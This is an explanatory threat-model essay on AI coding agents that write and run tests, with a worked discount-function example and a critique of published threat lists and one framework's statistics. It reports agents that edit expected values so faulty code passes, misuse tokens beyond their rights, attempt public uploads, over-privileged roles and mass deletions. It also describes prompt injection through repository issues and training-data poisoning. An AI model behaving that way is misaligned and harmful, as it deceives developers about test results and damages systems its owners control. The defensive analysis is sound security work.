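# Threat model for AI-generated testing environments: hallucinated artifacts, prompt injection, poisoned training data and privilege escalation

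## What is an AI-generated testing environment, and what is a threat model of one?

Software testing means examining a program, usually by running it, to find defects before users do. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, divides a test into four parts: the input, the program under test, the output, and the test oracle, which decides whether the output is correct. The oracle is usually the difficult part, because the right answers for most real programs take a lot of work to determine. Tests can show that a program has defects, but passing them doesn't prove that it has none, according to the *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the entry-level syllabus of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB).

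Language models now do much of this work. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the tools execute the model's action, the outcome goes back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task counts as complete. The paper cites a survey of 128,018 active projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, in which between 22% and 29% showed traces of coding agents as of February 2026. An AI-generated testing environment is everything such an agent puts together to test a program: the test code, the test data, the configuration, the outside software it installs, and the setup of the machine that runs it all.

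### A discount function, step by step

Take an online shop whose repository (the project's files and their history) contains this Python function:

```python
def apply_discount(price, percent):
    """Return the price after taking off the given percentage."""
    return price - percent
```

The function is wrong because it subtracts the percentage as if it were a sum of money. With a 20 percent discount, the error doesn't show at a price of 100, where the function correctly returns 80. At a price of 50, it returns 30 instead of 40. A developer who hasn't noticed the error asks a coding agent to test the function.

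The agent first reads the function, the existing tests, the README file that explains the project, and perhaps an issue (a public report on the project's page) in which a customer complained about a price. All of this text goes into the model's input along with the developer's request.

Then it writes a test file. The first test calls the function with 100 and 20 and expects 80. The second uses 50 and 20, and its expected result, or oracle, depends on what the model works from. A model that works from the description under the function's name will write 40, and one that works from the code will write 30, so the two versions of this test differ by one digit. Mughal and Bilal call the second kind of oracle implementation-derived. It matches what the code currently does, so it catches later changes but misses existing bugs.

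The shop's checkout code fetches the percentage from a customer database. To test this code, the agent writes a mock, a stand-in for the database that always returns 20. If the real database stores the rate as 0.20, the mock hides the mismatch.

The test file also needs outside software, such as a testing tool and a small package for comparing amounts of money. The agent downloads these dependencies from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, where strangers publish code under names they choose.

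Next the agent runs the tests. Many projects do this through continuous integration (CI), a service that builds and tests software automatically whenever its code changes. The machine that runs a CI job is called a runner. In GitHub's example, a runner copies the repository, installs testing software and then runs commands that evaluate the code. Agents can work there too. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes a temporary environment, powered by the company's CI service, in which the agent explores code, changes it and runs tests. The shop's runner also holds a secret, meaning a password, key or token that gives access to a system. Here the secret is a token for publishing new versions of the shop to its live server. The tests don't need the token, but it is on the runner because the same job also publishes the shop.

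Suppose the second test expects 40. It fails because the function returns 30, and the failure message goes back to the model. The agent can make the test pass either by correcting the function to multiply the price by `1 - percent / 100` or by changing the 40 in the test to 30. If it changes the test, the shop has a fault-enforcing test, one that passes on the faulty code and will fail once somebody fixes the code. Either way, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed change that developers can review and merge, and correctly reports that all tests pass.

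### What a threat model contains

MDN's *Threat modeling*, a guide on Mozilla's documentation site for web developers, defines a threat as anything that could harm a system's functionality or data. An attack is a threat that someone carries out, and a vulnerability is a weakness that makes the attack possible. Risk is the likelihood of a threat and the severity of its impact. A threat model sets these out in a structured way for one system. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, treats threat modeling as a form of risk assessment that models both the attacking and defending sides.

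MDN organizes threat modeling around four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the team did a good enough job. For the second question, it suggests starting from published lists. *Governance Controls for AI-Generated Test Artifacts in Autonomous Software Testing* (Bajaj and Khetan, 2026) provides one such list, with eight threats for AI-generated testing environments.

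We can describe what can go wrong in the shop with four parts. Assets are the things worth protecting. Sources of harm are the people or processes that could damage them. Entry points are the places where harm can get in. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, has analysts identify entry points early, along with the access rights an application grants to outsiders. Trust boundaries are the points where data or control passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. The table marks the assets, entry points and trust boundaries at each step of the example. Sources of harm can act at any step, so they need a separate discussion.

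| Step | Asset at stake | Entry point | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | The developer's instructions | README, issues, code comments | From text by strangers to the model's input |
| Write the tests | A correct oracle | The model's training data and guesses | From model output to code that runs |
| Install packages | The runner | The public registry | From strangers' code to the shop's machine |
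| Run the tests | The publishing token, the repository | The test code and its dependencies | From the test process to the rest of the runner and the internet |
| Repair failures | The tests' power to detect the fault | Error messages and logs | From program output back to the model's input |
| Report success | The developer's decision to merge | The agent's summary | From the agent's report to human judgment |

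MDN's examples of assets are user data, passwords, session information and unpublished drafts. A testing environment also has a more unusual asset, the pass or fail verdict that people act on. Someone who can make the shop's tests pass on faulty code can get a wrong price into the live shop without ever touching the shop's token.

Some of the boundaries in the table are not enforced in practice. By default, everything in a GitHub CI job runs in a single trust domain, according to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), an account of how the company secures agents on its runners. Tokens sit in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the machine can see, so the shop's test can see the shop's token. That was reasonable for scripts that do the same thing on every run, but an agent takes in untrusted text and makes choices while it runs, so the company's engineers assume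 it will try to read and write things it should not. GitHub's *Security Architecture* assumes an adversary that can take over a component and make it do anything its privileges allow.

The usual way to enforce a boundary is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code inside it can reach. GitHub runs the agent in its own container, sends its internet traffic through a firewall and keeps the tokens outside the container. But *SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025), which presents a suite of 51 checks for such environments, reports anecdotally that some researchers run model-written code directly on a personal laptop with few or no protections.

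### Three sources of harm

MDN's definition of a threat model includes potential adversaries, but MDN advises against describing attackers in much detail because that can bias the analysis. Another reason not to focus on attackers when modeling threats from coding agents is that quite often no attacker is involved.

One bad outcome in the shop would be the publishing token appearing in a public log. An outside attacker could cause this by opening an issue that contains an instruction for any agent reading it to print the machine's environment variables. This is prompt injection, text placed in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction against its operator's wishes. GitHub describes how such an attack can lead an agent with command-line access to read configuration files, keys and logs, then post the credentials it finds to a public issue or comment.

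The same leak could happen by mistake. If a test fails for no visible reason, the model might add a line that prints every environment variable to help diagnose the failure, as programmers also do.

The token could also leak because the agent is trying to get the tests to pass. An installation step might fail for lack of permission, and the agent might then use the token on the runner, which happens to have broader rights. The command is logged with the token in it. Nobody attacked the shop, and it would be odd to call the agent's action a slip, since it did get the tests running.

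Agents have attempted harmful actions with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three actions by the company's own agent that an automatic check blocked inside the company. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. When asked to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control. In a long session, it tried to kill processes across about two thousand groups of containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The agent seems to have been pursuing its goal in the first case and making an error in the second, but the accounts are too short to establish the cause.

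An agent that works in a loop until the tests pass will tend to keep whichever edit makes them pass. GitHub's engineers write that agents "are determined to accomplish their tasks by any means", but this behavior doesn't require a motive. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed while no longer checking the updated behavior. Because the loop is driven by failures, a test that passes for the wrong reason doesn't prompt the agent to fix it.

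The three sources can also share an entry point. Rabin and colleagues note that a malicious developer may train a model to insert harmful code, and that insecure or badly curated training data can leave vulnerabilities in a model without anyone intending harm. In practice, the sources differ in which defenses work against them. Screening issues for hidden instructions would block the attacker's route to the shop's token but leave the other two open, while removing the token from the test runner closes all three.

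### What changes when a model does the work

People also write bad tests, install dubious packages and quietly change expected values, but with an agent, the same system writes the test, runs it and interprets the result. The ISTQB syllabus says that some independence between author and tester helps to find defects because the two have different cognitive biases. This argument is about people, but it probably applies to agents too, since a model that misread the shop's description when it wrote the function may well misread it the same way when it writes the test. The syllabus adds that independence does not replace familiarity, and that developers find many defects in their own code, so an agent's tests of its own work still have some value, even without a second opinion.

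Until recently a person supplied one. Santana, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 15 professional testers between October 2024 and January 2025 for *Software Testing with Large Language Models*. Eight used models to draft test cases and five used them in running tests, and the testers stressed that a human had to check the output. A tester who does so has a chance to spot the 30 before it enters the test suite.

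The agent's own tests often matter a lot because few other tests may cover its changes. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor et al., 2026) found that existing tests executed 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java projects and only 27.0% in Python. In nearly two thirds of the Python pull requests, no existing test touched any changed line. Agents changed tests in only 49.6% of the pull requests that altered code under test. But they may still change tests more often than people do. Milanese and colleagues studied 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java repositories and estimated that, for changes of equal size in the same project, the odds of a pull request changing test code were 1.65 times higher when an agent took part. Those pull requests added tests more often and modified or deleted existing ones less often. Each new test needs an oracle, so agents often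 face the choice between 40 and 30.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Only about 16% had a recorded review in which a human took part. The 61% is weaker evidence about agents than it seems, because in repositories that received pull requests from both agents and humans, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the humans' went without review. The difference in who reviewed them was larger. Among the reviewed pull requests in those repositories, humans alone handled 8% of the agents' and 25% of the humans'. Someone may also have read the code without leaving a record. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of repositories merging every agent pull request without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

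A careful review of the pull request can keep a bad test out of the shop's code, but it comes too late to prevent a token from leaking. The agent ran the test and installed its dependencies before it opened the pull request, so any token they leaked was exposed before the review began.

A permission prompt asks the user to approve a command before it runs. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of these prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. Most commands are presumably harmless, so the high approval rate proves little by itself. Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of them refused it, and the rate was about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The testers may have been careless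 because they were not working on their own code, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces the prompts. But even if the true refusal rate were three times as high, most users would still approve the command.

That product is a classifier that judges each action in the user's place. It blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on several of the company's plans. Another model is therefore now often the first to check an agent's command. The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and changing a 40 to a 30 in a test file doesn't fit any of those categories.

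## Which threats have been listed, and how is each described and scored?

Published threat lists influence which threats a testing team looks for, so their contents and the sources of their numbers matter. The list closest to the shop's situation is part of a framework that Bajaj and Khetan proposed in June 2026. In their design, a language model writes test artifacts, meaning any product of testing work, such as test code, test data, configuration, scripts or result reports. Five modules, covering validity, security, explainability, compliance and audit records, then check each artifact before anything runs it.

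### The eight threats

The eight entries are hallucinated artifacts, malicious script generation, insecure dependency execution, prompt injection, poisoned training data, privilege escalation, compliance violations and execution manipulation. Bajaj and Khetan don't define them or give examples.

A hallucinated test artifact refers to something that doesn't exist, such as a refund function the shop never had, or gives an expected result with no basis. Malicious script generation presumably means that the model writes a script that does damage, and insecure dependency execution presumably means that a test installs and runs outside software that is hostile or has a known flaw. Poisoned training data is data that someone has tampered with so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Privilege escalation means gaining access beyond what the owner granted. A compliance violation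 breaks a law, a standard or a contract, for example by copying real customer records into test data. Execution manipulation alters a test run so that the reported result no longer reflects how the software behaves, for example by skipping the failing test and reporting that everything passed.

The table applies these readings to the shop.

| Threat | Entry point | Attacker needed? | What it harms | Evidence it leaves | Main defense |
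|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated artifacts | The model's guesses | No | The oracle, or a test that can't run | An error for a missing name; often nothing for a wrong expected value | Compare names with the code and expected values with the specification |
| Malicious scripts | Model output that reaches the command line | No, since a careless deletion does the same damage | Files, data, running services | Commands in the job log | A sandbox with little access |
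| Prompt injection | README, issues, comments, error messages | Yes | The developer's control of the agent | The planted text and the agent's log | Keep secrets away from an agent that reads strangers' text |
| Insecure dependencies | The public registry | Only for a hostile package | The runner and its secrets | Installation log, network traffic | A list of approved packages with fixed versions |
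| Poisoned training data | The model's training, before the shop uses it | Yes | Potentially every test the model writes | Almost nothing in the shop | Vet the model's source; check its output independently |
| Privilege escalation | Test code, or a token with broad rights | No | The boundary around the runner | Access logs of the systems it reached | Short-lived tokens with narrow rights |
| Compliance violations | Test data, logs, missing approvals | No | Customers' privacy, the company's legal position | The copied data, or a gap in the records | Artificial test data and a record of who approved what |
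| Execution manipulation | Test files, CI configuration, the result report | No | The pass or fail verdict | The change history; a different result on a second run | Rerun protected tests on a clean machine |

Only two of the eight threats need an attacker, and carelessly collected training data can have much the same effect as poisoned data. Bajaj and Khetan call privilege escalation and execution manipulation "attacks", but an agent trying to make tests pass can do both by itself.

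The evidence column is probably more useful for deciding where to focus effort. People notice a deleted database, but a test with the wrong expected value of 30 passes every day and its log entries look normal, so the shop learns about the error from a customer, if at all.

### One incident, six entries

The listed threats overlap because they are different kinds of thing. Poisoned training data is a cause, while prompt injection and insecure dependencies are ways for harm to get in. Malicious scripts and hallucinated tests are model outputs. Privilege escalation and execution manipulation are effects, and a compliance violation is a legal judgment on what happened.

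Suppose a stranger opens an issue in the shop's repository that tells any agent reading it to install a package. The agent writes a setup script that fetches and runs the package, which takes the publishing token, copies customer records to a server abroad and then marks the tests as passed. This single incident is a prompt injection, a malicious script, an insecure dependency, a privilege escalation, a compliance violation and an execution manipulation.

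This overlap does little harm in brainstorming, because a team that lists the same incident six times has still identified it. It causes problems when incidents are counted, because two teams could file the same incident under different headings and report different threat levels for identical systems. Detection rates also become hard to interpret, since a system that catches the planted text has arguably caught the compliance violation too.

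*Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (T Y and Nath, 2026) sorts threats only by where they originate. It covers agents that carry out authorized attacks on a client's systems to find vulnerabilities, and it separates weaknesses an agent inherits from its model from those that appear only once a developer adds memory, communication with other agents, or tools. Poisoned training data and prompt injection are inherited, while most problems with packages and tokens come from the tools. This distinction helps with assigning work, because the shop can't retrain the model but can change which tools the agent gets. Compliance violations fit neither group, which seems right because they are consequences of weaknesses.

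*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) separates attacks from errors by counting a failure as a successful penetration only if there is a feasible path for an adversary, a defined threat model, an observable behavior that the AI shaped, and a violation of something the system is supposed to achieve. By these criteria, the expected value of 30 is a penetration if a planted comment led the model to it and an ordinary error if the model simply copied the code. Both produce the same wrong price, so a threat model for testing should include both but count them separately.

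### How OWASP, MITRE and NIST classify the same threats

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 risks for language model applications on August 3, 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the top five, in order, as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, and data and model poisoning. The lower half consists of unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper output handling, which ranks last. Excessive agency means that a system has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its task requires. Improper output handling means that other software uses the model's output without checking it, as a test runner does when it executes a newly generated test.

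Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail for its classifiers to sort, according to project co-chair Steve Wilson, quoted by the security company ReversingLabs. The project then used the records to test the practitioners' vote.

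Prompt injection came first in the vote, although the incident records contain relatively few cases of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Practitioners may be overrating it, but the records may also undercount it. Vulnerability databases mostly collect flaws in named products, and a company whose own test runner acted on a planted comment has little reason to file a report. The low count is therefore weak evidence either way. Michael Bargury of Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement (2026), says expert opinion and incident records match most closely on excessive agency, now third. Zenity sells security for agents, so Bargury has an interest in the topic, but readers can check his claim against the full list.

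OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents in December 2025. It fits the shop better in some respects because it covers what agents do with tools and credentials. It also includes accidents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports that agents may misuse legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, and may unintentionally leak credentials they inherited. Two other entries come close to covering a false test report. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes one as attackers exploiting people's excessive trust in agent output, and the other as compromised or malicious agents that deviate from their goals. Neither quite fits an agent that edits a test to make the run finish, because that agent is not under attack or, in any useful sense, malicious.

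MITRE, a US research nonprofit, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It separates tactics, which are an adversary's goals, from techniques, which are the means of achieving them. For example, privilege escalation is a tactic, and stealing an unprotected token is a technique that may be used to achieve it. This separation avoids much of the overlap in the eight-item list, but the catalogue leaves out threats that arise without an adversary.

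Each technique also has a maturity rating, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "Realized" that a real attacker has used it in an incident. The ratings measure how strong the evidence is that a technique can work, but not how often it is used.

The next table matches the eight threats to these classifications. The numbers in the second column are ranks. The last column uses the four attack classes in NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* summarizes these as evasion (crafting inputs that a trained model gets wrong), poisoning, privacy attacks (extracting information) and abuse (turning a system to a purpose its owner did not intend).

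| Threat | OWASP, language models | OWASP, agents | ATLAS entry and maturity | NIST class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated artifacts | Misinformation (7) | No close match | Publish Hallucinated Entities: Demonstrated | None |
| Malicious scripts | Improper output handling (10), excessive agency (3) | Unexpected Code Execution | AI Agent Tool Invocation: Demonstrated | Abuse, if an attacker is behind it |
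| Prompt injection | Prompt injection (1) | Agent Goal Hijack | LLM Prompt Injection; its triggered form: Demonstrated | Abuse |
| Insecure dependencies | Supply chain (4) | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Malicious Package: Realized | None |
| Poisoned training data | Data and model poisoning (5) | No close match | Training Data Poisoning: Realized | Poisoning |
| Privilege escalation | Excessive agency (3) | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Privilege Escalation (a tactic, unrated); Unsecured Credentials: Realized | None |
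| Compliance violations | Sensitive information disclosure (2), in part | No close match | None | Privacy, in part |
| Execution manipulation | No close match | Tool Misuse and Exploitation, in part | Impact (a tactic, unrated) | None |

Execution manipulation matches the OWASP and MITRE entries least well. The closest match is a remark in MITRE's description of the Impact tactic that business processes can look fine even though an adversary has altered them. A team that built its threat model from the OWASP lists alone could cover tokens, packages and planted text thoroughly and never ask whether the pass or fail verdict is genuine. This is the best argument for a list specific to testing, whatever the flaws of the existing one.

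The table covers hallucination only in part. It includes the case where a model invents the name of a package or website and an adversary registers it. It doesn't include wrong expected values, because they give an adversary nothing to register.

The maturity ratings also depend on how the catalogue divides threats into entries. Training Data Poisoning is rated "Realized", the highest level, while Poison AI Model, whose description includes training a model on poisoned data, has only the middle rating. The Training Data Poisoning entry covers predictive systems such as image classifiers as well as language models, so its rating doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a model that writes tests.

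Any such mapping will soon be out of date. MITRE counted 66 techniques in September 2025, and Vectra AI counted 84 in November. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the catalogue has since moved to monthly releases.

### The formula and the risk sum

None of these classifications gives a team a number for its own system. Bajaj and Khetan try to, starting from Bayes' rule:

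P(F | A) = P(A | F) × P(F) / P(A)

Here A is the generated artifact and F is a "governance failure", their term for an artifact that turns out to be wrong, unsafe or against the rules. P(F) is the share of all artifacts that fail. P(A | F) is how common artifacts like this one are among the failures, and P(A) is how common they are among all artifacts.

For example, suppose 2% of the shop's generated tests leak a secret. A line that prints environment variables appears in 60% of the leaking tests and in 3% of all the tests. The probability that a test with that line leaks a secret is 0.60 × 0.02 / 0.03, or 40%, compared with 2% before the shop saw the line.

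The second step multiplies the probability of each kind of failure by its impact, I, and adds up the results:

R = P(F₁ | A) × I₁ + P(F₂ | A) × I₂ + …

Suppose a test has a 40% chance of leaking a token, which would cost the shop $50,000, and a 10% chance of hiding a wrong price, which would cost $1,000. The risk is $20,000 plus $100. If the shop instead estimates the cost of a leak at $5,000, the total drops to $2,100, even though the probabilities haven't changed. The total therefore depends mostly on the shop's estimate of what a leak would cost.

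Because the entries overlap, the sum can count the same harm twice. If the shop enters the leak as both privilege escalation and a compliance violation, each at full cost, the total becomes $40,100 for the same test. The sum is correct only if each impact covers a separate harm, and the eight-item list doesn't separate them.

The framework then calculates a reliability score by taking a weighted sum of the five modules' scores and subtracting the risk times a constant. It rejects artifacts with a low score or sends them to an expert. The weights are 0.29 for validation, 0.25 for security, 0.18 for explainability, 0.16 for compliance and 0.12 for audit. If each module scores from 0 to 1, a test that gets 0 for security and 1 for everything else still gets 0.75 before the subtraction. Whether it runs depends on the constant and the cutoff, and Bajaj and Khetan give neither. A rule that no test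 may run if it fails the security check would avoid the problem.

Bajaj and Khetan argue that their approach has better theoretical support than the usual rules of thumb. Bayes' rule is sound, and multiplying probability by impact is standard practice. But a team with no data on how often its tests leak secrets will have to guess the probability, which makes the resulting score a guess too.

### What a detection rate of 89.9% means

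Bajaj and Khetan report that their framework detected 95.6% of compliance violations, 94.5% of hallucinated scripts, 92.8% of malicious dependency calls, 89.9% of prompt injections and 88.7% of privilege escalation patterns. The rates of successful mitigation are 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points lower. The paper gives no separate rates for malicious scripts, poisoned training data or execution manipulation. The omission of poisoned data is understandable, since a single test rarely reveals what happened during a model's training.

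The practical value of these rates depends on how rare the threat is. If 100 of 10,000 artifacts (1%) carry an injection and the rest are harmless, the framework catches about 90 of the 100 at its 89.9% detection rate. At its overall false positive rate of 3.1%, it also flags about 307 of the 9,900 harmless artifacts, so only 90 of the 397 alarms, or 23%, are real. If only one artifact in a thousand carried an injection, about 3% of alarms would be real.

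This calculation is rough because it applies the whole framework's false positive rate to a single threat, as the paper gives no separate rate for injections. At a 1% injection rate, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be real.

A filter like this could still be worth having, because reading 397 artifacts to find 90 injections is far better than reading 10,000. But the reader may get used to false alarms, much as the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands after many harmless ones. The filter also misses about ten injections, and an attacker needs only one and can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10.1% chance of slipping past, seven attempts would give the attacker a better than even chance of getting through at least once, and a competent attacker would do better than that by learning from the failures.

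Bajaj and Khetan report a validation precision, normally the share of alarms that are real, of 95.7%. Given their recall of 94.9% (the share of bad artifacts that the framework catches) and false positive rate of 3.1%, this precision is possible only if about 42% of the artifacts in the test were bad. If 1% were bad, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 24%.

### How far to trust the numbers

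Allahbakhsh and colleagues want a report on an attack test to state what the adversary could do, what behavior the attack induced, how often it succeeded and under what conditions, which objective it violated, and what the impact was. Bajaj and Khetan give little beyond detection and mitigation rates. They mention prompt injections, insecure scripts and malicious dependencies but don't describe any attack cases or say how many there were. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a rate of 89.9% comes from a thousand varied injections or from many copies of one obvious sentence.

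They don't name the model that wrote the tests either, calling it only a "Transformer-based LLM", a description that fits nearly every language model in use. They name the model used for the checks as RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that researchers often train to sort text into categories. Without the name of the test-writing model, nobody can repeat the experiment or tell whether the results apply to the agents that teams use now.

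The main result is an 89.6% reduction in risk. By the paper's formula, this is the difference between the risk before and after, divided by the risk before. But both risks depend on impact values, which the paper doesn't give. It's also unclear what "before" refers to. The expected baseline would be AI testing without the framework, but the paper's comparison lists a 52.4% risk reduction for that system and 47.1% for traditional testing.

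Bajaj and Khetan ran an ablation study, which removes one part of a system at a time to see how much each contributes. They conclude that validation and security matter most. Removing security had the largest reported effect, raising risk by 23.1%. The only other results are for removing explainability, compliance and audit. They report no result for removing validation, the module with the largest weight, so the ablation doesn't support their conclusion about validation.

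The accuracy figures that Bajaj and Khetan report are inconsistent with their other figures. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, so whatever the mix of good and bad artifacts, it has to lie between the share of bad ones that the framework catches, 94.9%, and the share of good ones that it lets through, 96.9%. They report 94.3%. For AI testing without the framework, accuracy should lie between 79.8% and 85.7%, but they report 72.8%. Perhaps the figures describe different sets of decisions. If so, they don't explain which, and the same problem affects the base-rate calculation above.

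The 95% confidence intervals look wrong too. Each is exactly the mean plus or minus one standard deviation, a range that would normally contain about 68% of individual results. With four runs, a common approximation would give the same intervals, but Bajaj and Khetan don't report the number of runs. I suspect the intervals are mislabeled. This matters less than the missing attack cases, because a correct interval would only show how much the results vary between runs of the same undescribed test.

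The choice of data raises a more basic doubt about where the attacks came from. Bajaj and Khetan describe their main dataset, Defects4J, as a combination of real bugs from open-source Java projects, test cases and the fixes. The other, PROMISE, is described as containing software metrics and defect records. These are ordinary programming mistakes, and neither description includes planted instructions, hostile packages or stolen tokens, so the attacks must have come from somewhere else. The reference for PROMISE is also confusing because it points to a file in a repository named "se-requirements-classification". The name suggests a collection of software requirements sorted by type, which would be an odd source for defect records and even more so for attacks.

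Researchers could use Defects4J to measure one of the eight threats fairly well. It has a faulty and a fixed version of each program, so they can run a generated test on both. Comparing the results would reveal fault-enforcing tests, like the one that expects 30. Bajaj and Khetan report that the share of hallucinated artifacts fell from 17.9% to 4.5% with their framework. This kind of comparison could have supported at least part of that figure, but they don't explain how they decided what counted as hallucinated.

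Researchers could also use the dataset to stage attacks. They would plant instructions in the comments of some projects, let a named agent write and run tests for those projects on a machine with a fake token, and count how often the token left the machine with and without the checks. They would also need untouched copies of the same projects to measure false alarms, and someone who knew how the checks worked to try to get past them.

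## How often do generated tests refer to things that do not exist or check the wrong result?

Bajaj and Khetan's figure for hallucinated artifacts, 17.9% before their checks, doesn't distinguish between failures that need different defenses. A generated test can name something that doesn't exist, expect a wrong result, record a fault as correct behavior, or check almost nothing. Here is one of each for the shop's discount function, which returns 30 instead of 40 for a price of 50 and a discount of 20 percent:

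```python
def test_missing_function():
    assert apply_discount_code(50, "SUMMER20") == 40

def test_wrong_value():
    assert apply_discount(50, 20) == 45

def test_recorded_fault():
    assert apply_discount(50, 20) == 30

def test_almost_nothing():
    assert apply_discount(50, 20) is not None
```

The shop has no function called `apply_discount_code`. The expected result of 45 matches neither the description nor the code, so the model probably miscalculated. The expected result of 30 is what the faulty code returns. The last test passes as long as the function returns anything, even a negative price.

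The next table shows the results of these tests before and after somebody corrects the function. It also includes the test the shop needs, which expects 40.

| Test | Faulty function | Corrected function |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a missing function | Fails | Fails |
| Expects 45 | Fails | Fails |
| Expects 30 | Passes | Fails |
| Checks only that there is a result | Passes | Passes |
| Expects 40 | Fails | Passes |

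A developer who doesn't know about the fault sees only the middle column, where two of the bad tests pass and the one good test fails along with the broken ones. Most of the trouble with generated tests comes from being unable to tell good tests from bad ones by whether they pass.

### Where the right answer comes from

The oracle problem is the difficulty of reliably judging whether a program's output is correct. Mughal and Bilal sort their 83 studies by the oracle's source of authority, which is what a developer could cite to defend a verdict, and they distinguish seven such sources. The table shows how each applies to the price of 50 and how many studies rely mainly on it.

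| Source of authority | Verdict in the shop | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A written description of what the program should do | 40, from the text under the function's name | 35 |
| The current code or its existing tests | 30 | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | Probably 40, since models know how discounts work | 17 |
| Criteria that a person supplies | Whatever the shop's owner says | 7 |
| A separate implementation | Whatever the shop's invoicing program calculates | 5 |
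| An earlier version of the program | Whatever last month's release returned | 2 |
| Obvious signs of trouble, such as a crash | Any number is fine | 0 |

An expected result of 40 is easier to defend if the model took it from the description than if it guessed, but nobody can tell from the test file which it did.

In 42 of the 83 studies, the oracle needs no specification. This is convenient because everyday software rarely has one, but it leaves a developer with less to consult when someone disputes a verdict. Mughal and Bilal's ranking of the sources rests on a conceptual argument, not measured error rates. They note that a defective specification can be worse than a well-tested second implementation. For example, if the shop switched to fixed-sum discounts last year and nobody updated the description, 30 is the right answer and the test that expects 40 is wrong.

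The review is less useful for finding out how often oracles fail, because its counts show what researchers write about, which may differ from what happens most often. Of the 83 studies, 60 discuss hallucination, 44 report observing it, and 38 report weak or missing assertions (the statements in a test that check a result). Only 11 report assertions so strict that they reject correct behavior. To judge an oracle, 52 studies compare it with a known good one, while only 13 plant faults in the code to see whether the oracle catches them.

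### Invented names and wrong values

In *Call-Chain-Aware LLM-Based Test Generation for Java Projects*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, write tests for 2,971 methods in 14 projects from Defects4J. Before any repairs, 13.8% of the tests referred to nonexistent program elements or misused real ones.

Invented names make up less than a third of these errors. About 3.3% of all tests referred to a method, field or constant that doesn't exist, and 0.7% to a nonexistent class or test helper. More often, the model misused code that does exist. It tried to access private or protected members (3.6%), imported a class from the wrong package (2.9%), passed arguments of the wrong type (1.9%), or misused abstract classes and interfaces (1.4%). A Java compiler rejects nearly all of these mistakes before the test runs, so they waste time but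 do little harm. An invented name for a downloadable package is more dangerous, because a stranger can register a package under that name.

Another 9.0% of the tests expected an outcome that the program didn't produce. Nearly all of these had a wrong value or condition, and 0.2% expected an exception (an error that the program raises deliberately) that didn't occur.

But "wrong" in this count means that the test's expected result differs from the code's actual result. If Wang and colleagues had run their tool on the shop's function, they would have counted the test that expects 40 as a hallucination and accepted the one that expects 30. This probably matters little in their experiment, because they used project versions in which developers had already fixed a known bug, so most of the 9.0% are likely to be real mistakes by the model. On code with more faults, the same measure would count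 more correct tests as wrong.

Wang and colleagues' tool repairs failing tests by changing the assertions to match what the code does. They acknowledge that a passing test records current behavior without establishing that it is correct.

These rates probably overstate how often the best current agents invent names, since the model was small enough to run on a single graphics card. But the tool gave the model the constructors and calling methods it needed, and a model without that help would presumably invent more names.

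Stronger models also do badly when the test has to expose a bug. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models 832 real bugs from Defects4J and asked each model for a fix and additional tests. They counted a test as valid if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the developers' corrected version. The share of valid tests was 30.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 34.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 48.4% for GPT-5.

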